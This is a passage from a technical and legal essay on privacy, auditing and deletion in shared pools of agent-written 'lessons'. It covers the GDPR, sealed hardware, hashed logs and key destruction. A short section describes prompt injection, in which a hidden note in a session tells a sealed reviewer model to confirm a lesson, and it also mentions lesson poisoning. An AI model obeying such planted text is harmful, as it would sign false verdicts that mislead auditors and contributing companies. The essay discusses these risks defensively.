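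A lesson pool is a collection of text, not an AI system, but the Act could still affect it through the agents that load its lessons. If a high-risk agent suddenly started rejecting applicants, a log that omitted the lessons in use might not show why. Article 12 does not explicitly require a record of each lesson, and even a complete list of loaded lessons would not show which customers' sessions they came from.

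Two other provisions fit lesson pools better. Under Article 15, the developer of a high-risk system that keeps learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later behavior and, where appropriate, protect the system against poisoning of its training data. It is unclear whether a written lesson counts as training data, but poisoning one poses the same danger. Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its developer planned and documented in advance. A developer could plan for lessons about file formats, but would struggle to describe in advance all the advice that other customers' agents might write.

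The six months is also longer than the 30 days after which model companies delete sessions, so a company with a high-risk agent would have to keep its own records rather than rely on OpenAI or Anthropic. Those records need not include every word, since Article 12 concerns events.

### Whether a sanitized lesson is still personal data

The GDPR's limits on storage and its right to erasure don't apply to a lesson that contains no personal data. Article 4(1) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account the cost and time required.

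The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this test on September 4, 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, replacing each author's name with a code that only the agency could match to the name. After complaints, the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the agency should have told the authors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

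A lower court sided with the agency in 2023, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back. Three parts of its reasoning matter for lessons. First, a personal opinion relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking. Second, data with codes instead of names remain personal for whoever holds the list linking codes to names, but may be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable means of finding out who is behind the code. Third, the agency's duty to name recipients arose when it collected the comments, so the duty depended on whether the agency, rather than Deloitte, could identify the authors.

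The lesson about semicolons passes easily because it is a fact about a file format, and another company that reads it learns nothing about the clerk. A lesson such as "the head of purchasing at a furniture wholesaler in Lyon prefers to approve exports herself" would fail, because a competitor could probably find out who she is. Removing the name is therefore not enough when the remaining details identify one person.

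The second part of the judgment could help a pool that keeps coded links to its sources. Suppose each lesson carries a code for the session it came from, and only the vendor has the list that links codes to sessions. The code is personal data for the vendor as long as the vendor can use it to find the clerk. It may be meaningless to the other 29 companies, but the vendor must make sure that they can't identify the clerk by other means, such as a distinctive phrase or a sales contact at the wholesaler. Under the third part, when the wholesaler tells the clerk who will receive personal data, it may have to name the vendor's other customers, at least as a category, even if they will see only coded data.

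The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, took a similar approach to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant and the developer can show this. The opinion does not cover pools of written lessons, but the same evidence would be useful for them. In FederatedSkill's audit, 5.08% of sensitive items remained in the edits, so the audit would not be enough to call all of the edits anonymous.

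Passing the test also doesn't remove obligations under contracts or trade secret law. The wholesaler could still sue over disclosure of the rule about offering free delivery before a discount, even if the rule contains no personal data.

### Hashes in a permanent log

An operator that wants to delete a session but keep proof of what it contained can store a hash, or short fingerprint, of the text. If someone later produces a copy of the session, the operator can calculate the copy's hash and check whether it matches the stored one. The hash would outlast the session if it were kept in a log that people can add entries to but not remove them from.

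A hash can identify a person even though it looks random. If the vendor stores the hash of a clerk's six-digit employee number, anyone who knows the format can hash all one million possible numbers in about a second and find the match. A long session is far harder to guess, but someone who has a copy can confirm that it is the one in the log. The vendor can also use the hash to identify the clerk for as long as it keeps the session.

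In its *Guidelines 02/2025* on blockchains, published for consultation in April 2025, the European Data Protection Board generally advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if this would conflict with data protection. A blockchain is a shared log that its participants can't easily change afterwards. The board considers that a hash of personal data can itself be personal data, and recommends combining the data with a secret random value or key before hashing. The operator stores the data and the secret outside the chain, where it can delete them. Once they are deleted, the hash should no longer identify the person.

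The board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for ignoring an erasure request. If an operator has put identifiable data into a permanent log without planning for deletion, it might have to delete the whole log. The guidelines concern blockchains, but the reasoning applies to any log that nobody can edit, including one run by a single vendor.

*EDPS v SRB* came five months after the draft and makes the answer depend more clearly on who holds the hash:

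| Record | For the vendor | For the other 29 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolon lesson without any source code | Not personal | Not personal |
| Coded link to a session that the vendor keeps | Personal | Probably not, if they can't identify the clerk |
| Keyed hash of a session that the vendor keeps | Personal | Probably not, without the key |
| Keyed hash after the vendor deletes the session and the key | Probably not personal | Probably not personal |

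*The table applies the court's test to the invented example and assumes that no other details identify the clerk.*

Once the vendor has deleted the key, as in the last row, it can no longer check whether a session that the wholesaler produces a year later is the original. If it keeps the key, it can check, but the hash may remain personal data because the vendor could match it to a copy of the session. An operator could delete the session after 30 days and the key only when it withdraws the lesson. Until then, it would need a reason for keeping the key, and it would have to be able to delete the key earlier if the clerk had a valid claim to erasure.

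## Checking sessions in sealed hardware and keeping logs without the text

A stored hash can confirm that a session is the original, but judging the lesson still requires reading the session. A program could do this in sealed hardware, an area of a processor designed to keep its contents from everyone, including the machine's owner. The wholesaler would encrypt its session so that only this program could open it. A model inside would compare the session with the semicolon lesson and release only a verdict. The vendor could then learn that the repaired export was missing invoices without learning how many invoices the wholesaler sends, or to whom.

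Google and Apple already use sealed programs to process private text for other purposes.

### How a phone checks a program it can't see

Sealed hardware encrypts a program's memory, so the operating system and the machine's administrators see only scrambled data. Encryption alone would not protect the wholesaler, because the vendor could seal a program that copies every session to a file. Before sending anything, the wholesaler therefore needs an attestation, which is a signed statement from the hardware about which program it is running.

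Google uses attestation in confidential federated analytics, a system for collecting statistics from phones, which Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, announced in March 2025. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a later version, which works as follows:

1. Google publishes the source code of a key service, which controls the decryption keys, and of the programs that process the data. Anyone can compile the code, get exactly the same program files and calculate their hashes.
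2. Google enters the hashes in a public transparency log, where nobody can change or remove an entry without detection.
3. The processor that runs the key service calculates the hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's maker has certified.
4. A phone with data to send checks the signature and looks for the hash in the public log. It also checks that the encryption key it has received comes from that key service.
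5. The phone encrypts its data and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data and the privacy settings they must use. The policy must be in the public log too, so that Google can't secretly give different phones different policies.
6. When a processing program requests the decryption key, the key service compares that program's own attestation with the policy and refuses if they don't match.
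7. The approved programs combine the uploads, add noise and release only the result to Google.

The phone checks one machine, which then checks all the others, so Google can process the data after the phone goes offline. The key service also records how much of the privacy budget each group of uploads has used. It stores this record with the keys, so an operator who erased the record to use the data again would lose the keys too. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes an earlier version, in which the phone also compares the policy with its user's settings.

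### From counting words to reading transcripts

In October 2025, Google added a language model to the system. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it works in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. If users turn on the "Improve for everyone" setting, their phones encrypt and upload some transcripts. In sealed hardware made by AMD, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters sorts each transcript by topic. Another program counts the topics and adds noise at ε = 1 before Google sees the totals. The model starts afresh for each upload, so one transcript can't affect how it handles the next.

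Lagzdin and Ramage present this as a guarantee for each user, but Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two descriptions match only if each phone uploads once, because the ε values of several uploads add up.

Lagzdin and Ramage also describe a possible use that is closer to testing lessons. A second model in the sealed hardware can rate the summaries that the phone's own model wrote, which requires comparing a private text with a shorter text derived from it. Developers see only noisy statistics about the ratings. A lesson is also a short text derived from a private one, so a vendor could adapt the method.

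The model's small size limits what it can check. According to slides from a USENIX privacy conference in June 2026, Google's production systems still used the 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors, in batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs. Models with more than 20 billion parameters were too slow and needed too much memory. A small model can sort a transcript by topic, but it could easily overlook a missing invoice count in a long session.

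### Apple's system and what the public logs contain

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes sealed servers that answer requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attestation matches software in a public log. The server returns the answer and deletes the request.

| | Google's confidential federated analytics | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
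| Purpose | Statistics about many users | An answer for one user |
| Who receives the result | Google | The user |
| What remains afterwards | Encrypted uploads, until their keys expire | Nothing from the request |
| What the public log contains | Hashes of the key service and the access policies | Hashes of all software on the servers |
| Who makes the chips | Outside companies, such as AMD | Apple |

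Both public logs record which code the servers may run, but not what users said. A researcher can use them to check that Google's programs add noise or that Apple's software has no function for saving requests. An inspector could not use either log to check whether an export stopped at a semicolon. Apple also left out general-purpose logging, because engineers might save users' data by accident while fixing a fault.

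Google's log also omits the question that developers put to the model. The access policy fixes only the noise, which protects users whatever the question is. In a lesson test, however, the question determines what the verdict means. "Does this session support the lesson?" will get fewer false approvals than "Could this session support the lesson?", so the vendor would have to include the exact question and the model's version in the policy.

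### What a verdict can give away

Several yes-or-no verdicts together can reveal a secret. If the vendor could ask the sealed model any yes-or-no question about the wholesaler's session, it could learn a whole-number discount between 0% and 100% in at most seven questions. It could ask whether the discount is above 50%, then whether it is above 25% or 75%, depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. The access policy would therefore have to limit the questions and how often the vendor could use each session. In Google's standard setup, each upload can count toward only one result.

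The vendor could also add noise to the count of supporting sessions, as Google does. If all 30 companies submitted one session each, the noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of 1.4, which is small enough to distinguish three supporting sessions from twelve. But the vendor could not find out which session contradicted the lesson, so it could not ask that company what had gone wrong.

Without noise, planted inputs can expose a real one even if the hardware works perfectly. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues give an example in which Alice's upload falls into either one category or two, one of them embarrassing. An attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads that fall into one category and 17 that fall into two. If the system reports the 83rd-lowest category count, the result is 1 or 2 depending only on Alice's upload. The attack resembles the one in the tests of Clio, where planted chats exposed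 a patient's disease. Google prevents it by adding noise to the reported count too.

### Attacks on the hardware

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on sealed hardware. In each, someone with access to the machine attaches a small device to its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the first two work only with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also works against the newest protections from Intel and AMD. It can also defeat attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which Google planned to use to run larger models in its system.

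Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer about a different attack, which requires access to the motherboard. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that this hardware is supposed to withstand physical access.

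For a lesson pool, the objection matters most if the vendor owns the server, because the vendor is the party the wholesaler wants to keep out. If a cloud company owns the server, the vendor would need help from someone in the data center to attack it physically. However, Tom's Hardware reports on a flaw in AMD's hardware, made public in 2026, that let a malicious cloud company read sealed memory and forge attestations using software alone.

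Apple does plan for physical attacks. It photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors part of the process. It also hides users' identities from the system that distributes requests, so that an attacker who has broken into one server can't direct a particular person's requests to it. Hiding identities works well with millions of users, but it would protect contributors much less in a pool of 30 companies.

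However, Apple's users have to trust the company more than this suggests. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee. Google's design assumes that Google and the chip maker are independent and don't collude.

Even intact hardware leaks some information. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues name three sources: the length of the encrypted data, the time a program takes and its pattern of memory use. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to find more such leaks, and they present a version of Google's system with a second layer of protection that keeps individual numbers secret if the hardware fails. Phones encrypt their numbers in a way that lets the server add them up without decrypting them, and small groups of phones hold the pieces needed to decrypt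 the noisy total.

This second layer is only for totals, so it can't protect a session that a model has to read. The wholesaler could test the lesson on its own machine and contribute a 1 or a 0 to the total, but the vendor would then have to trust the wholesaler's answer.

### A sealed model can still be fooled

Attestation shows which program read a session, not whether the session is true. A fraudster could hide an instruction in the session, such as a note telling the reviewer to confirm the lesson. The hardware would still run the approved model, but it could sign the wrong verdict.

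Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes the underlying weakness as models acting on text they cannot verify. He tested 15 models on eight attacks based on real incidents. Among the models with complete results, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. The attacks were designed to trigger forbidden actions rather than false verdicts, so the rates may differ for a model that reviews lessons.

Sealing makes such errors harder to find because nobody can read the session and notice the hidden note. The vendor could reduce the risk by having the model answer narrow questions, such as whether the file and the database contain the same number of invoices, and having ordinary code compare the numbers. That would catch the 106 missing invoices if both numbers were genuine.

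The wholesaler's computer could still send an invented session. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) suggest sealing the program through which an agent makes its tool calls, although they have not built this. Sealing the program would make it much harder to invent a session or leave out an action, but a staged session would still pass.

### A log entry for the semicolon lesson

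No matter who or what reads the session, the vendor needs a record that outlasts it. Several designs for agent audit logs leave out the text. Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, stores hashes and basic facts, such as the time and the tool, and keeps the encrypted contents elsewhere. *Mandato* (2026) replaces sensitive values with hashes, so that someone can disclose and check a value later without the log holding it. Both record what agents did rather than where lessons came from, but a vendor could use the same methods for a lesson pool.

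The entry below is an illustration that assumes the wholesaler's fix worked and the log has one entry for each session behind a lesson.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lesson | Semicolons in customer names, version 2 |
| Salted hash of the session | 7c41…e09b |
| Keyed pseudonym of the customer | 58d2…a310 |
| Sanitizer | Version 3.1 |
| Lesson-writing model | Version of October 2026 |
| Independent supporters so far | 3 companies, none of which had loaded the lesson |
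| Test on dummy data | Fixed 20 of 20 exports with semicolons between columns, 0 of 10 with commas |
| Sealed check of the session | Export complete after the fix; checker version 1.4 |
| Session expires | January 4, 2027 |
| Lesson expires | June 5, 2027, unless the vendor tests it again |

*Invented example. Real hashes are longer.*

The entry keeps two pieces of evidence that sanitizing could destroy. The sealed check confirms that no invoices are missing but does not reveal how many there are, and the test results show that the lesson applies only to some file formats.

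The version numbers help when a tool is faulty. If version 3.1 of the sanitizer missed names with accents, the vendor could find every lesson that version had processed. The vendor could also recheck lessons from a model that tended to invent steps. The lesson's expiry date forces a new test in case an update to the accounting software has changed how exports work.

Agent Flight Recorder saves the hashes of an agent's skills with every action. The vendor could use these hashes to avoid counting companies as supporters of the lesson when their agents had only followed it.

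### Salts and keyed pseudonyms

The wholesaler's eight-digit account number would be as easy to work out from a plain hash as the clerk's employee number. A computer that calculates ten million hashes per second would try all 100 million possibilities in ten seconds. Social Security numbers have ten times as many possibilities, but staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, noted in July 2024 that a computer can find one from its hash in seconds.

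A salt is a random value that the vendor adds to the data before hashing:

h = H(s ‖ session),

where H is the hash function, s is the salt and ‖ means that one follows the other. With a salt of 128 random bits, a guesser would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts for every possible text. The vendor must keep the salt with the session, outside the log. Otherwise, a guesser could add the known salt to each attempt, and an account number would again take ten seconds.

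A new salt for each session would be useless for counting companies, because the wholesaler's account number would produce a different hash every time. The pseudonym therefore uses a secret key K that stays the same:

p = HMAC(K, account number).

HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with data in a hash. The wholesaler always gets the same pseudonym, so the vendor can count its sessions as coming from one company. Without the key K, nobody can test guesses about which company a pseudonym belongs to. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) explains that reconnecting a pseudonym with a person requires extra information, such as a lookup table or a secret key. If an employee who does not inspect lessons holds K, the inspector can count companies without knowing their names.

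To stop the pseudonym from linking all of the wholesaler's entries, the vendor could hash the account number together with the lesson's number, giving each company a different pseudonym for each lesson. The inspector could still count the supporters of one lesson, but could no longer tell that the same company was behind ten suspicious lessons.

Salting or keying a hash does not by itself take a log entry outside privacy law. The final version of the EDPB's guidance on hashes in permanent logs, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, is dated July 7, 2026.

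### Preventing changes to the log

The vendor might want to change "3 companies" to "12 companies" after a harmful lesson has spread. A hash chain makes such changes visible, because each entry includes a hash that depends on all earlier entries:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i),

where r_i is the content of entry i and h_(i−1) is the hash in the entry before it. If the vendor changes one entry, its hash no longer matches the one used in the next.

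Bindschaedler and colleagues demonstrated two gaps in the chain by editing a log of 10,000 invented actions at ten positions. The chain revealed the edits at nine positions but missed the one to the last entry, because no entry follows it. It also can't reveal that the whole log has been replaced, since the vendor could recalculate every hash after a change.

Agent Flight Recorder closes both gaps by combining the hashes of 100 entries in pairs, repeating this with the results until one hash remains, and publishing that hash on a blockchain. If the vendor later replaces any of the 100 entries, the final hash will no longer match the published one. To prove that the wholesaler's entry is among them, the vendor needs to show only seven other hashes, without disclosing the other companies' entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publication costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries. The vendor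 could also deposit the hash with an auditor whom all 30 companies trust.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says published hashes show only that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since. An unchanged log can still be wrong. The vendor could also leave out sessions that contradict the lesson, and the hashes would still match.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) recommends comparing a log with records written by someone else. In Zhao's invented example, a company says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in a chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of an approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the company's claim. For another email, the server's log is lost, so an auditor can't tell whether it was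 approved. In the lesson pool, each company could keep its own list of the sessions it has sent and check that all of them appear in the vendor's log.

### The entry before and after deletion

The vendor deletes the wholesaler's session on January 4, along with its salt. What an inspector can find out changes on that date:

| Question | While the session exists | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lesson sound? | Can repeat the tests and see the original conditions | Can repeat the tests under the conditions in the entry |
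| How many independent contributors support it? | Can count pseudonyms and compare sessions for copied text | Can still count pseudonyms, but not compare sessions |
| Did the session really show it? | Can read the session and confirm its hash | Has only the earlier verdict |

The first answer changes least because a test doesn't depend on the session. For the second answer, the vendor can still use K to correct the count if two supporters turn out to be the same person.

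Answers to the third question suffer most, but the sealed check helps. The hardware can sign the verdict together with the hash of the program that produced it, which is stronger evidence than a note from the vendor's staff. But if the vendor later finds a flaw in version 1.4 of the checker, nobody can repeat the check. Zhao would call the claim undecidable from then on, though the wholesaler could still settle it by producing its own copy of the session and the salt.

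### Who should hold the session until then

The vendor does not have to store the session. If it does, it could keep the session encrypted on its server and give the key to someone else.

| Who holds the key | Who can read the session alone | Who can block an inspection alone | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Staff read sessions without a good reason |
| Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Wholesaler | A dishonest contributor destroys the evidence |
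| Outside auditor | Auditor | Auditor | One more company can read all 30 companies' sessions |
| All three, with any two shares enough | Nobody | Nobody | Two of them work together |

The choice depends on whom the inspector suspects. If the vendor may have altered a lesson, the vendor shouldn't control the evidence. If the contributor may be a fraudster, it shouldn't be able to delete the session just before an inspection. Splitting the key with Shamir's secret sharing, which secure aggregation uses to handle dropouts, covers both cases. The auditor can open a suspicious session with either the vendor or the wholesaler, without needing the other.

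Splitting the key restricts only later access. If the vendor hosts the agent, its systems have already processed the session. Splitting the key also requires a willing auditor, and companies told Lycklama and colleagues that finding a second operator is hard even for secure aggregation.

An auditor who needs three sessions should not receive a key to thousands. Bindschaedler and colleagues solve this by deriving keys in two steps:

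K_t = HKDF(master key, batch t)

k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, event i)

HKDF derives the key for each event from one batch key, K_t, and does not work in reverse. The vendor can give the auditor the keys for three events, and the auditor can't calculate any others from them. But if a court orders the vendor to hand over K_t, the recipient can open every event in that batch.

### Destroying the key

Destroying the key to an encrypted session makes every copy unreadable, including copies in backups that the vendor can't easily find. The log can stay as it is. In Kodathala's system, for example, an erasure request clears the encrypted contents but leaves the rows, so the hash chain remains intact.

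To make one event unreadable in Agent Flight Recorder, the vendor has to destroy K_t, because anyone with K_t can recalculate the event's own key. Destroying K_t makes the whole batch unreadable, so the vendor must first encrypt any events it wants to keep under a new key. When a key is split three ways, at least two holders must delete their shares, since any two remaining shares can open the session.

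Google's key service erases keys on a schedule, but Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues say outsiders can't verify this. The service has no trusted clock and gets the time from the operator's machines. A badly wrong clock would stop phones from uploading new data, so the operator has a reason to keep it accurate.

Destroying the session's key also does not erase what the lesson kept from it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent invented secrets, let the system write summaries and then deleted the original records. A single question recovered about two-thirds of the secrets, compared with none when the agent had never received them. The summaries copied the records word for word, so a sanitized lesson would probably reveal less. When the system used its record of each summary's sources to remove or rebuild every affected summary, no secrets were recovered.

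*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) builds this link into the encryption. Each summary's key depends on the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote the summary. Destroying one message's key therefore makes all the texts derived from that message unreadable, and nobody has to find them first. In the paper's largest test, an attacker who later obtained all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each text had a separate key, and none when the keys were linked.

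The price is the loss of texts that contained nothing private. If users delete a share p of the messages at random, a text that draws on f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f.

When users deleted 1% of messages, 73.0% of the summaries written from whole conversations became unreadable, compared with 3.8% of the texts written from four messages at a time. Ameur and colleagues could restore what was lost by having the model write new summaries from the remaining messages.

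By the same formula, a lesson merged from 40 sessions would have a 33% chance of disappearing if companies withdrew 1% of their sessions at random. A vendor that deletes all sessions after 30 days could not use linked keys for its lessons, because every lesson would disappear with its sources. It could reserve linked keys for companies that want their sessions and everything derived from them removed when they leave the pool. Even then, readable copies that agents at other companies had already saved would remain.
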